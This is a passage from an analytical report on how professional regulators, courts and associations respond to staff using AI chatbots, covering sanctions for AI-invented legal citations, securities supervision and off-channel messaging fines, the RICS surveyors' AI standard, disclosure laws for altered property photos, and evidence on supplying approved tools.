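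Accountants have an especially clear rule, which was prompted by outsourcing. Under the code of the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' association, members who pass client information to an outside provider must either have a contract that keeps it confidential or get the client's specific consent. Someone with a consumer chatbot account usually has neither. Section 7216 of the US tax code also makes it a crime, with some exceptions, for tax preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's tax return information without permission. The maximum penalty includes a year in prison. More than half of the AI users in tax and accounting surveyed by the Thomson Reuters Institute used AI to prepare returns, so the law could affect many of them.

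Insurance agents have received less guidance. The model bulletin on AI that US state insurance commissioners adopted in December 2023 addresses insurers, not agents. New York's Department of Financial Services, which licenses agents, issued more relevant guidance in October 2024 on how its existing cybersecurity regulation applies to AI. The guidance added no requirements but suggested that companies whose staff use applications such as ChatGPT consider blocking queries that might expose customers' private information.

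### Fines, referrals and suspensions

American judges have punished lawyers for false citations generated by AI since 2023, when two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual penalty at $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). That December a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for not being candid or apologetic enough.

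The largest sums go to opponents, who can ask the court to make the other side pay for the time they spent dealing with false citations. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the errors. Such awards make mistakes more expensive and give opponents a financial reason to look for them.

Suspensions seem to be much rarer. In November 2023 Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. He had cited cases invented by ChatGPT and then blamed an intern. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, decided that fines were too weak a response to invented citations. She removed three lawyers at a large firm from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar.

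English judges have also referred lawyers to their regulators. In June 2025 the High Court did so in two cases it heard together. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's own research and cited 18 cases that did not exist. The court also warned that guidance alone was not enough, and that the profession's leaders had to take practical steps to make lawyers comply with it.

In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases from Charlotin's database and found that nearly every grave error had serious consequences. Such consequences were more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or repeated the mistake, and much less common when they admitted it promptly. Lawyers who own up quickly may also have made smaller mistakes, so candour may not explain the whole difference. Still, a lawyer who discovers an invented case in her own brief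 has good reason to tell the judge.

Judges can fine a lawyer or bar her from their court, but they can't withdraw a state licence. Licensing bodies can, but their proceedings are slow and often confidential in the early stages, so it is hard to say how many referrals have ended in discipline. Nearly all the known penalties were for false content in court papers. Unusually, the immigration adviser in *Munir* had to explain to judges what he had put into a chatbot.

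### What firms must supervise

In the American securities industry, the duty falls mainly on firms. FINRA describes its rules as "technologically neutral" in the generative AI chapter of its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. Based on its supervision rule, FINRA suggests in that chapter that firms could set up a formal process for reviewing and approving AI tools, test them for privacy and accuracy, and oversee them centrally. In another chapter, it recommends checking the default settings of suppliers' products, which would help with AI features that suppliers add without notice.

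FINRA's report usually lists what its examiners found firms doing wrong in each area, but the generative AI chapter contains no such findings and does not discuss staff who use personal accounts. *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, does address them. It advises firms to consider training staff and supplying approved tools to reduce "off-channel GenAI usage", a phrase borrowed from the industry's trouble with unrecorded messages.

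FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026. In it, 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA oversees about 3,184 firms (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*), so about 800 have reported using it. Brokers at some of the other 2,400 probably use ChatGPT without their firm's knowledge. Much of the new material concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement. FINRA suggests keeping them out of trading and payment systems, logging what they do and making clear who can shut them down.

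Regulators can also loosen existing duties. In July 2026 FINRA proposed dropping its general requirement that a senior person approve communications to retail customers before use. Firms would instead write procedures for deciding which ones still need approval, and support them with training and monitoring. Advisor Perspectives notes that firms would remain responsible for anything AI wrote. If FINRA adopts the proposal, a broker's AI-written newsletter might reach customers without a supervisor having read it.

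The SEC examines investment advisers as well as brokers. For the 2026 fiscal year, its examiners planned to assess whether firms had adequate policies for monitoring and supervising AI, according to the law firm Foley. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) states that such lists create no obligations. The list for 2027, which the SEC (2026) announced in October, again includes emerging technologies and advisers' compliance programmes. But Hunter reports that the emphasis has moved from what firms claim about their AI to how they defend themselves against criminals who use it, for example to fake a chief executive's voice. Examiners may therefore spend less time on what a firm's own staff type into chatbots.

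Canada's securities regulators explained in a December 2024 notice that their laws are also technology-neutral, and that the notice did not change them. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority holds solicitors accountable for work done through the people they supervise, and requires firms to have an effective system for supervising clients' matters. Neither rule mentions AI, but both cover work done with it. A solicitor remains accountable for a brief that a chatbot helped to write even if he wrongly believes that his staff can't use AI, as one in *Munir* did.

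### The fines for unrecorded messages

The best precedent for applying an old duty to a new tool is the SEC's fines over business messages on apps such as WhatsApp. American securities firms must keep many of their business messages so that regulators can read them later. From December 2021 the SEC fined firms whose staff had discussed business in texts and messaging apps on their own phones, where the firm kept no copy. It did this under the existing duty, without needing a rule about WhatsApp. Many of the firms had policies against such messages, and the SEC penalised them for failing to make staff comply and for not having the records.

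Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (2024) gives the total up to October 2023. BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Nets 26 More Settlements* (2024) and A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines* cover later rounds.

| Period | Firms charged | Penalties | Average per firm |
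|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to October 2023 | 40 | More than $1.5 billion | About $38 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | More than $390 million | About $15 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | More than $63 million | About $5 million |

The average penalty fell, probably because the SEC started with the largest banks and moved on to smaller firms. In 2024 Senvest Management, an independent investment adviser, paid $6.5 million. Firms that reported themselves paid less than they would have otherwise. Most accounts put total penalties above $2 billion. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* gives about $2.7 billion, perhaps because it includes other regulators' fines.

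Dan Zimon, writing in Advisor Perspectives, thinks advisers' use of chatbots could go the same way. He imagines an examiner asking a few advisers how they use AI in a normal week. They answer honestly, because they don't think they are doing anything wrong, and their answers show that they aren't following the firm's written ban. SEC rules require an advisory firm's compliance programme to suit the risks it faces, so the ban itself would be evidence against the firm.

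So far this is only a forecast. Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have penalised an adviser or broker for using an AI tool without approval. The SEC's best-known AI cases against advisers concern false advertising. In March 2024 two firms paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

The precedent may not carry over. A WhatsApp message is plainly a communication, but a question typed into ChatGPT has no human recipient, and a firm's lawyers could argue that it isn't a record the firm must keep. That argument would be stronger for an adviser than for a broker, because the record-keeping rules are narrower for advisers, according to Carlton Fields. A regulator may also be able to get a copy of a text from the other person's phone, while the only other copy of a chatbot conversation is with the AI company.

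The SEC has also become less interested in such cases. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* describes the messaging fines as a sore spot for the agency's critics and quotes its chairman, Paul Atkins, on moving resources away from "record-setting penalties" and towards fraud. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 348 in 2026, while civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion to $343 million. The SEC still brings some cases about compliance and customer information, but they can be small. Hunter reports, for example, that an adviser paid $175,000 in October 2026 for not carrying out its identity-theft programme.

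### Whether penalties deter

Manasco, the Alabama judge, wrote that if fines and public embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

But the number of cases could rise even if the penalties worked, because far more lawyers now use AI. In 8am's surveys, the share of legal professionals using general-purpose AI grew by a factor of about 2.2 in a year. Charlotin's database has 361 entries for American lawyers from 2026 up to 12 October, which would come to about 460 by the end of the year if the pace held. That is also about 2.2 times the 2025 total, so the number of cases per user has hardly changed.

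That result has several possible explanations. Lawyers who use AI probably use it more often than they did a year ago, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases, so care could have improved even though the rate per user did not change. Better AI models, rather than fines, may have produced that improvement. Or the fines may have had no effect, and the better models may have offset the extra use.

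The penalties are small when spread over all users. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers. If 62% of them use AI, as in Texas, then 460 cases a year is about one for every 1,750 users. At $15,500 per case, the expected fine is about $9 per user a year. Few lawyers think in averages, though, and many never file anything in court. A litigator who doesn't check her citations runs a far higher risk than one who does, and she may fear being named in a judge's order more than the fine. These fines don't apply in an insurance agency or a medical practice, where nobody files citations in court.

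Researchers could test deterrence better by counting false citations in the filings themselves, since judges who have just fined someone are likely to look harder for them. They could take a random sample of briefs filed in one federal district before and after a large local fine, run the citations through a free checker, and compare the results with those from a district without such a fine. This would also show whether standing orders help. The federal court for southern Texas warned lawyers in May 2025 against using AI without checking its output, and in July one of its judges sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case. That brief doesn't show that the warning failed, because nobody knows how many others it prevented.

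Even a strong result would apply only to false citations, which opponents can look up. Uploading client papers leaves no such trace in the finished work, so a regulator has to look for it. Examinations could find some unapproved use, but they are infrequent. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026) reports that the SEC expects to examine about 11% of investment advisers in the 2027 fiscal year, down from 15%. At that rate, an adviser would be examined once every nine years on average. If examiners spotted unapproved use on one visit in four, an adviser's yearly chance of being caught would be below 3%. In the two-agent example, a penalty would then have to exceed about 500 units, or ten years of an agent's income, to outweigh the gain from using the chatbot. The SEC plans to use AI to search firms' records, which may help examiners find more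 on each visit, but a prompt typed on a personal phone won't be in those records.

Employees can see conduct that examiners can't. The SEC paid more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in the 2026 fiscal year, but it makes awards only when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. Someone who reports a three-person advisory firm for using ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to receive an award.

Fear of a future examination may still influence firms. *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 85% of respondents to a 2026 industry survey called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 points from 2025, even though there were no known fines for unapproved use. But *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) found that few firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI, so the concern has not yet led to much that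 an adviser would notice.

Licensing bodies could make detection more likely without creating new duties for professionals. Some American states randomly audit the accounts in which lawyers hold clients' money, without waiting for a complaint. A bar could similarly ask a random sample of lawyers which AI accounts they use for work, on what terms, and whether their clients agreed. Some would lie, but lying to a licensing body is itself grounds for discipline, and often a more serious matter than uploading a client's information.

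## The response that adds specific rules and supplies approved tools

California could already discipline estate agents for misleading advertisements before 2026, but none of its rules dealt specifically with photographs. An agent who wanted to edit a power line out of a picture had to judge whether that was misleading, while competing with agents who might be more lenient. *AB 2025* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter from Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, which made a similar complaint about rented homes. Consumer Reports argued that misleading pictures were probably illegal already, but that landlords were exploiting "a grey area in the law and a lack of enforcement", and it asked for "bright-line rules".

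Supporters of this response think general duties are too vague when professionals could lose clients, because each will interpret the duties as loosely as their rivals do. One remedy is a precise rule for everyone in the trade, so that nobody loses clients by obeying it. In the two-agent example, a ban that both agents obeyed would leave each with 50 instead of 44. The parents who bought AI for their teenagers but would have preferred a ban wanted this kind of remedy.

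The other remedy is to supply a vetted tool that is as easy to use as an unvetted one. In the example, the vetted chatbot has an expected cost of 2 and the unvetted one 10. An agent will choose the vetted one only if the extra effort of getting and using it is equivalent to a cost of less than 8 a year. If the vetted chatbot needs a separate login, a training course and a form for every document, agents may go back to their free accounts even if it writes equally good letters.

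### The surveyors' standard

The most detailed rule is the AI standard for surveyors that RICS (2026) brought into force in March. Besides the checks before a firm buys a tool, Pullinger and Rowlands set out duties for each piece of work. "Must" marks a requirement, and "should" marks good practice that a surveyor may replace with something equally effective.

Suppose a surveyor wants an AI tool to summarise a building's maintenance records for her report. Because she will rely on the summary, the standard applies, and she must record that it applies and why. Her firm must keep a register showing the tool, its purpose, and the dates of first use and next review. Before using the tool, she must tell the client in writing when and why she will use it. The contract must explain how the client can challenge the use of AI, seek redress and, if possible, opt out.

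Once she has the summary, a named and qualified surveyor must take responsibility for a written decision on whether it is reliable enough to use. The decision must list the assumptions, the main concerns and anything that could reduce them. If the summary isn't reliable enough, the client must receive that conclusion in writing. Firms that produce large numbers of outputs may check random samples.

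These duties require firms to produce documents, and a missing document is easier to prove than a lack of competence. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and expects judges to do the same. The law firm CMS notes in *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) that the standard also matters to professional indemnity insurers, who could ask to see a firm's register before renewing its policy.

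A surveyor who secretly pastes the records into a personal ChatGPT account would break several of these rules at once, but the rules could be enforced only if someone found out. The standard requires an AI policy only from firms that use AI or intend to, so a firm that wrongly believes its staff don't use AI may think it needs no policy. The standard also doesn't bind competitors who don't belong to RICS, and they can often survey a house without any of this paperwork.

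### Altered photographs of property

California's rule on photographs applies to every licensed agent in the state. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 723* (2025) requires agents who advertise a property for sale with a digitally altered image to say so on or next to the image and to provide a link or QR code to the original. An image counts as altered if software or AI has added, removed or changed something, such as furniture, paint, landscaping or the view from a window. Cropping, straightening and adjustments to light or colour don't count, as long as they don't change how the property is represented.

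An agent who brightens a photo of a dark kitchen therefore need not disclose the edit, but one who makes a dead lawn look green must label the picture. The California Department of Real Estate, which has enforced the law since 1 January 2026, warns that agents who fail to review AI-generated images may break it unintentionally. This could easily happen, because a tool used to remove a chair from a photo may also hide damage to the wall behind it.

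A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and six months in jail, and the department can suspend or revoke the agent's licence. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *AB 2025* (2026) predicts few prosecutions, because most cases will probably reach the department as complaints. The department was still writing detailed regulations in June 2026.

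A $10,000 fine may not be enough to deter an agent from using a fake photograph, even if the agent is certain to be fined. In the two-agent example, the gain from using the chatbot was 14 on an income of 50. For an American agent with the typical gross income of $59,200, the same proportion is about $16,600. If a fake photograph won as many clients, the gain would exceed the fine, so the threat to the agent's licence matters more.

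The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 723* (2025) gives the department's estimate of its long-term costs as $247,000 a year, or about 57 cents per licensee. That won't pay for many inspections, but anyone who visits the house can compare it with the photograph and complain.

The California Association of Realtors opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, arguing that even decluttering a photograph would trigger disclosure and expose honest agents to discipline. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, but removing a seller's old sofa from a photograph still counts as an alteration. A precise rule spares agents from judging which cases are harmless, so it will usually cover some harmless ones.

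Wisconsin leaves that judgement with agents. Its governor signed a disclosure law, Act 69, on 9 December 2025, according to *Forms Revision 2026* (2026), a memo by staff of the Wisconsin Realtors Association. From 1 January 2027, *Wis. Stat. § 452.136* (2026) requires agents to disclose an alteration only if it "creates a false or misleading impression of the property". Wisconsin already bans misleading advertising, so the new rule is hardly more precise than the old duty. It covers all advertising, not only images, so it might apply to an AI-written description that adds a nonexistent boat slip. In *Promoting Transparency and Consumer Confidence*, the association supports the change and gives the example of digitally removing a neighbouring building.

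AB 723 doesn't apply to owners who sell their own homes. A second California law, AB 2025, extends the same duties to rentals and applies to anyone who advertises one, including landlords without a licence. It became law on 27 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2025* (2026).

Real Estate News (2026) reports that New Jersey is considering limits on AI-generated listing images. The New York State Assembly bill *An act to amend the real property law* (2026) would require disclosure for both sales and rentals. New York City plans a rule for rental listings, and 6sqft's *New York legislation would require disclosure for AI-edited real estate listings* reports that the city would work with the listing websites StreetEasy and Zillow to enforce it. If the websites refused unlabelled pictures, the rule would reach everyone who advertises on them.

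Regulators without such a rule have mostly offered advice. New York's Department of State has told homebuyers to look for subtle defects in pictures, according to The Buffalo Criterion's *New York Department of State Issues New Trend Alert Warning Homebuyers*. This leaves the checking to buyers, who know the least about the house. The Mississippi Real Estate Commission restates existing duties, recommends that brokers find out how their agents use AI, and suggests that agents get clients' consent in the brokerage agreement.

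None of these property rules requires AI tools to be vetted. An agent can alter a picture with any free app and comply by labelling the picture. The rules also don't cover what happens to the seller's mortgage statement.

### Citations in court filings

By the spring of 2026, several Florida circuits had their own orders requiring people to disclose AI use in court documents and certify that the contents were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced these orders with one rule in opinion SC2026-0673. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A companion order stops local courts from imposing their own disclosure or certification requirements about AI. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit withdrew its order on 1 June through *Admin Order 26-24* (2026).

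The rule covers lawyers and people who represent themselves, so both sides of a case face the same requirement. After notice and a hearing, a judge can reprimand the signer, strike out the document, dismiss the case or order payment of the other side's costs.

Signers vouch for the grounds of a filing only to the best of their knowledge, but the new line about authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who believed an invented case was real has therefore broken the rule, though the judge doesn't have to punish her. The same is true if she mistyped a citation without using AI. The rule doesn't mention AI, so nobody has to decide whether a summary at the top of a Google search counts as AI.

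New York's court system also has a new rule, Part 161. According to NY Daily Record (2026), lawyers and parties who plan to use AI must understand its capabilities and limitations and make sure their filings cite no fictitious authorities. The second requirement is about as specific as Florida's, but the first is close to the general duty of competence.

These rules may change little for lawyers, since judges were already fining them for citing invented cases. The rules' main advantage is clarity. The table compares the rules that are in force or have a start date.

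| Rule | Who must follow it | How a breach is likely to come to light | Requires vetting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICS standard | RICS members and regulated firms | A client or RICS asks for the records | Yes |
| California AB 723 | Estate agents and people acting for them | A buyer visits the house | No |
| California AB 2025 | Anyone advertising a rental | A tenant visits the home | No |
| Wisconsin Act 69 | Estate agents, from January 2027 | A buyer visits the house | No |
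| Florida's signature rule | Anyone who signs a court filing | An opponent or judge looks up a citation | No |

The rules that are easiest to enforce apply to finished work that other people can check. Only the surveyors' standard covers how tools are chosen and how client data is handled, and it depends on records that surveyors write themselves.

### Tools and training from associations and health services

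A firm can buy a vetted chatbot for its staff, but a sole practitioner needs someone else to do the vetting. If 1,000 lawyers working alone would each spend a day assessing the same product, their association could do the job once for all of them. A supplier would also be more likely to answer the association's questions than a single lawyer's.

The National Association of Realtors already supplies some software through its subsidiary RPR, which gives members property records and market reports. RPR also has an AI tool that drafts social media posts and video scripts from market data. An agent who uses it to write about local prices does not need to upload client papers. The tool is less useful to an agent who wants to summarize an inspection report, the kind of task that puts client papers at risk.

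The Big "I" technology council mostly supplies insurance agencies with guides and training. These could help the many agencies where staff learn about new technology from one another, but they don't give agencies a vetted tool.

Many American state bars include a legal research service in lawyers' annual dues. A lawyer who drafts with a chatbot can use the service to check every case it cites at no extra cost, so price is no excuse for filing an invented one. The service does not protect the confidentiality of what she types into the chatbot.

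Health services have gone further by naming products, as NHS England and OntarioMD do for AI scribes. But an English practice must still assess a listed scribe itself, while a doctor can open a free account with an unvetted tool in minutes.

### Whether supplying a tool reduces unapproved use

The most impressive figures come from healthcare. *Threat Labs Report Healthcare 2026* (2026), from the security company Netskope, reports that use of personal AI apps in the sector fell from 82% to 32% in a year. TechTarget adds that use of employer-managed tools rose from 12% to 56%, and that the share of people switching between personal and managed tools rose from 5% to 10%. These figures seem to conflict with the 43% on personal accounts and 67% on managed ones that Healthcare Digital and IT Brief New Zealand took from Netskope's data.

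The two sets of figures agree if the first puts each person in only one group. Users with only personal accounts (32%), only managed accounts (56%) and both (10%) add up to 98%. Adding the 10% to each of the other groups gives 42% and 66%, almost the same as the other report's figures. On that reading, the share of users with any personal account fell from about 87% to 42%. That fall of about half is still large, but smaller than the three-fifths that the headline figure implies.

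It is also unclear how much of the fall came from supplying tools. Netskope found that 90% of organisations across all industries block some AI apps, and that the average one blocks ten that its staff are trying to use. If a hospital buys a chatbot and blocks ChatGPT in the same month, the traffic records can't show which change affected people's behaviour.

Another figure comes from Aona, a company that sells software to control AI use. Its *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* describes an unnamed customer where prompts sent outside the approved tool fell from 446 to 32 in 30 days. The customer already had an approved tool at the first count, so supplying one can't explain the fall. The fall came after unwanted platforms were blocked and checks were introduced on prompts before staff sent them. Aona also says the customer guided staff towards Microsoft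 Copilot.

The case study is therefore evidence about blocking tools, not supplying approved ones. Aona used a browser extension, which would probably miss staff who moved to their own phones. Nobody outside the company can check the result because the customer is anonymous.

*Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a Black Book Market Research survey in which front-line staff were 30% less likely to use shadow AI every week where their employer's AI governance was mature. But the survey covered only 136 front-line staff, of whom 39% used generic AI tools weekly. If half of the 136 worked at organisations with mature governance, the rates would be about 32% there and 46% elsewhere. With 68 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Mature governance also involves more than a good chatbot, and careful employers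 may attract careful staff.

In Netskope's records for all industries, the number of people caught breaking their organisation's rules on data in AI apps doubled in a year while the number of AI users tripled, so the share of users caught fell by about a third. Better tools may have helped, but Netskope thinks many violations go undetected because half of organisations have no enforceable data rules for these apps.

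None of these sources compares staff who received a tool with similar staff who didn't. They still make it likely that supplying a tool moves many people off personal accounts, especially if the employer also blocks the alternatives. They don't show that supplying a tool is enough on its own, and Gartner found that most people with a company tool also use their own, which suggests it isn't.

### Gaps, conflicts of interest and costs

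A disclosure rule doesn't ensure accuracy. Under AB 723, an agent can show a house with an invented sea view as long as she labels the picture and links to the original. Supporters can reply that the buyer can judge from the original, and that the older law against misrepresentation still applies. This reply is weaker for AI-written text, because there is often no original to link to. Florida's court required accuracy instead of disclosure, but that works best for facts that somebody can look up.

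Lists of approved tools soon become outdated. The number of AI apps that Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year. No association could review them all, and the products already on its list change too. But the average organisation uses only eight AI apps, so a short list with a review date for each entry would cover most of what people need.

The worry about who chooses the products is harder to dismiss. A state bar that picks a research service gives one company access to every lawyer in the state. Fastcase, which many bars have offered, now belongs to Clio, which also sells other software to lawyers. The National Association of Realtors invests in property technology companies through its venture fund. Members could judge an endorsement better if associations published the test results and what they receive from suppliers. Even a slightly biased choice may be safer than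 a consumer account, whose provider also has a commercial interest.

Compliance costs are highest per person for people who work alone. Suppose that the surveyors' register, policies, supplier letters and quarterly reviews take a firm 40 hours a year, whatever its size. That is 24 minutes each in a firm of 100 surveyors, but the full 40 hours for a sole practitioner. Suppose also that each surveyor spends 100 hours a year on written decisions about reliability. If a surveyor works 1,800 hours a year and earns 50 units, the total time is worth about 3.9 units for the sole practitioner and 2.8 for the surveyor in the large firm.

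Both figures are below 8, so both surveyors in the example would still choose the vetted tool. But the 8 is based on an expected loss of 10 from complaints and fines for using an unvetted tool. If weak enforcement led them to expect a loss of only 5, the vetted tool's advantage would shrink to 3. The surveyor in the large firm would still comply, but the sole practitioner would do better with a free account and no paperwork.

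The standard already lets a firm write one standing policy explaining why it uses AI for each kind of work, so it doesn't have to justify the tool again for every client. RICS could reduce the burden further by sending the questions to the main suppliers itself and publishing their answers, so that a sole practitioner would only have to read them.
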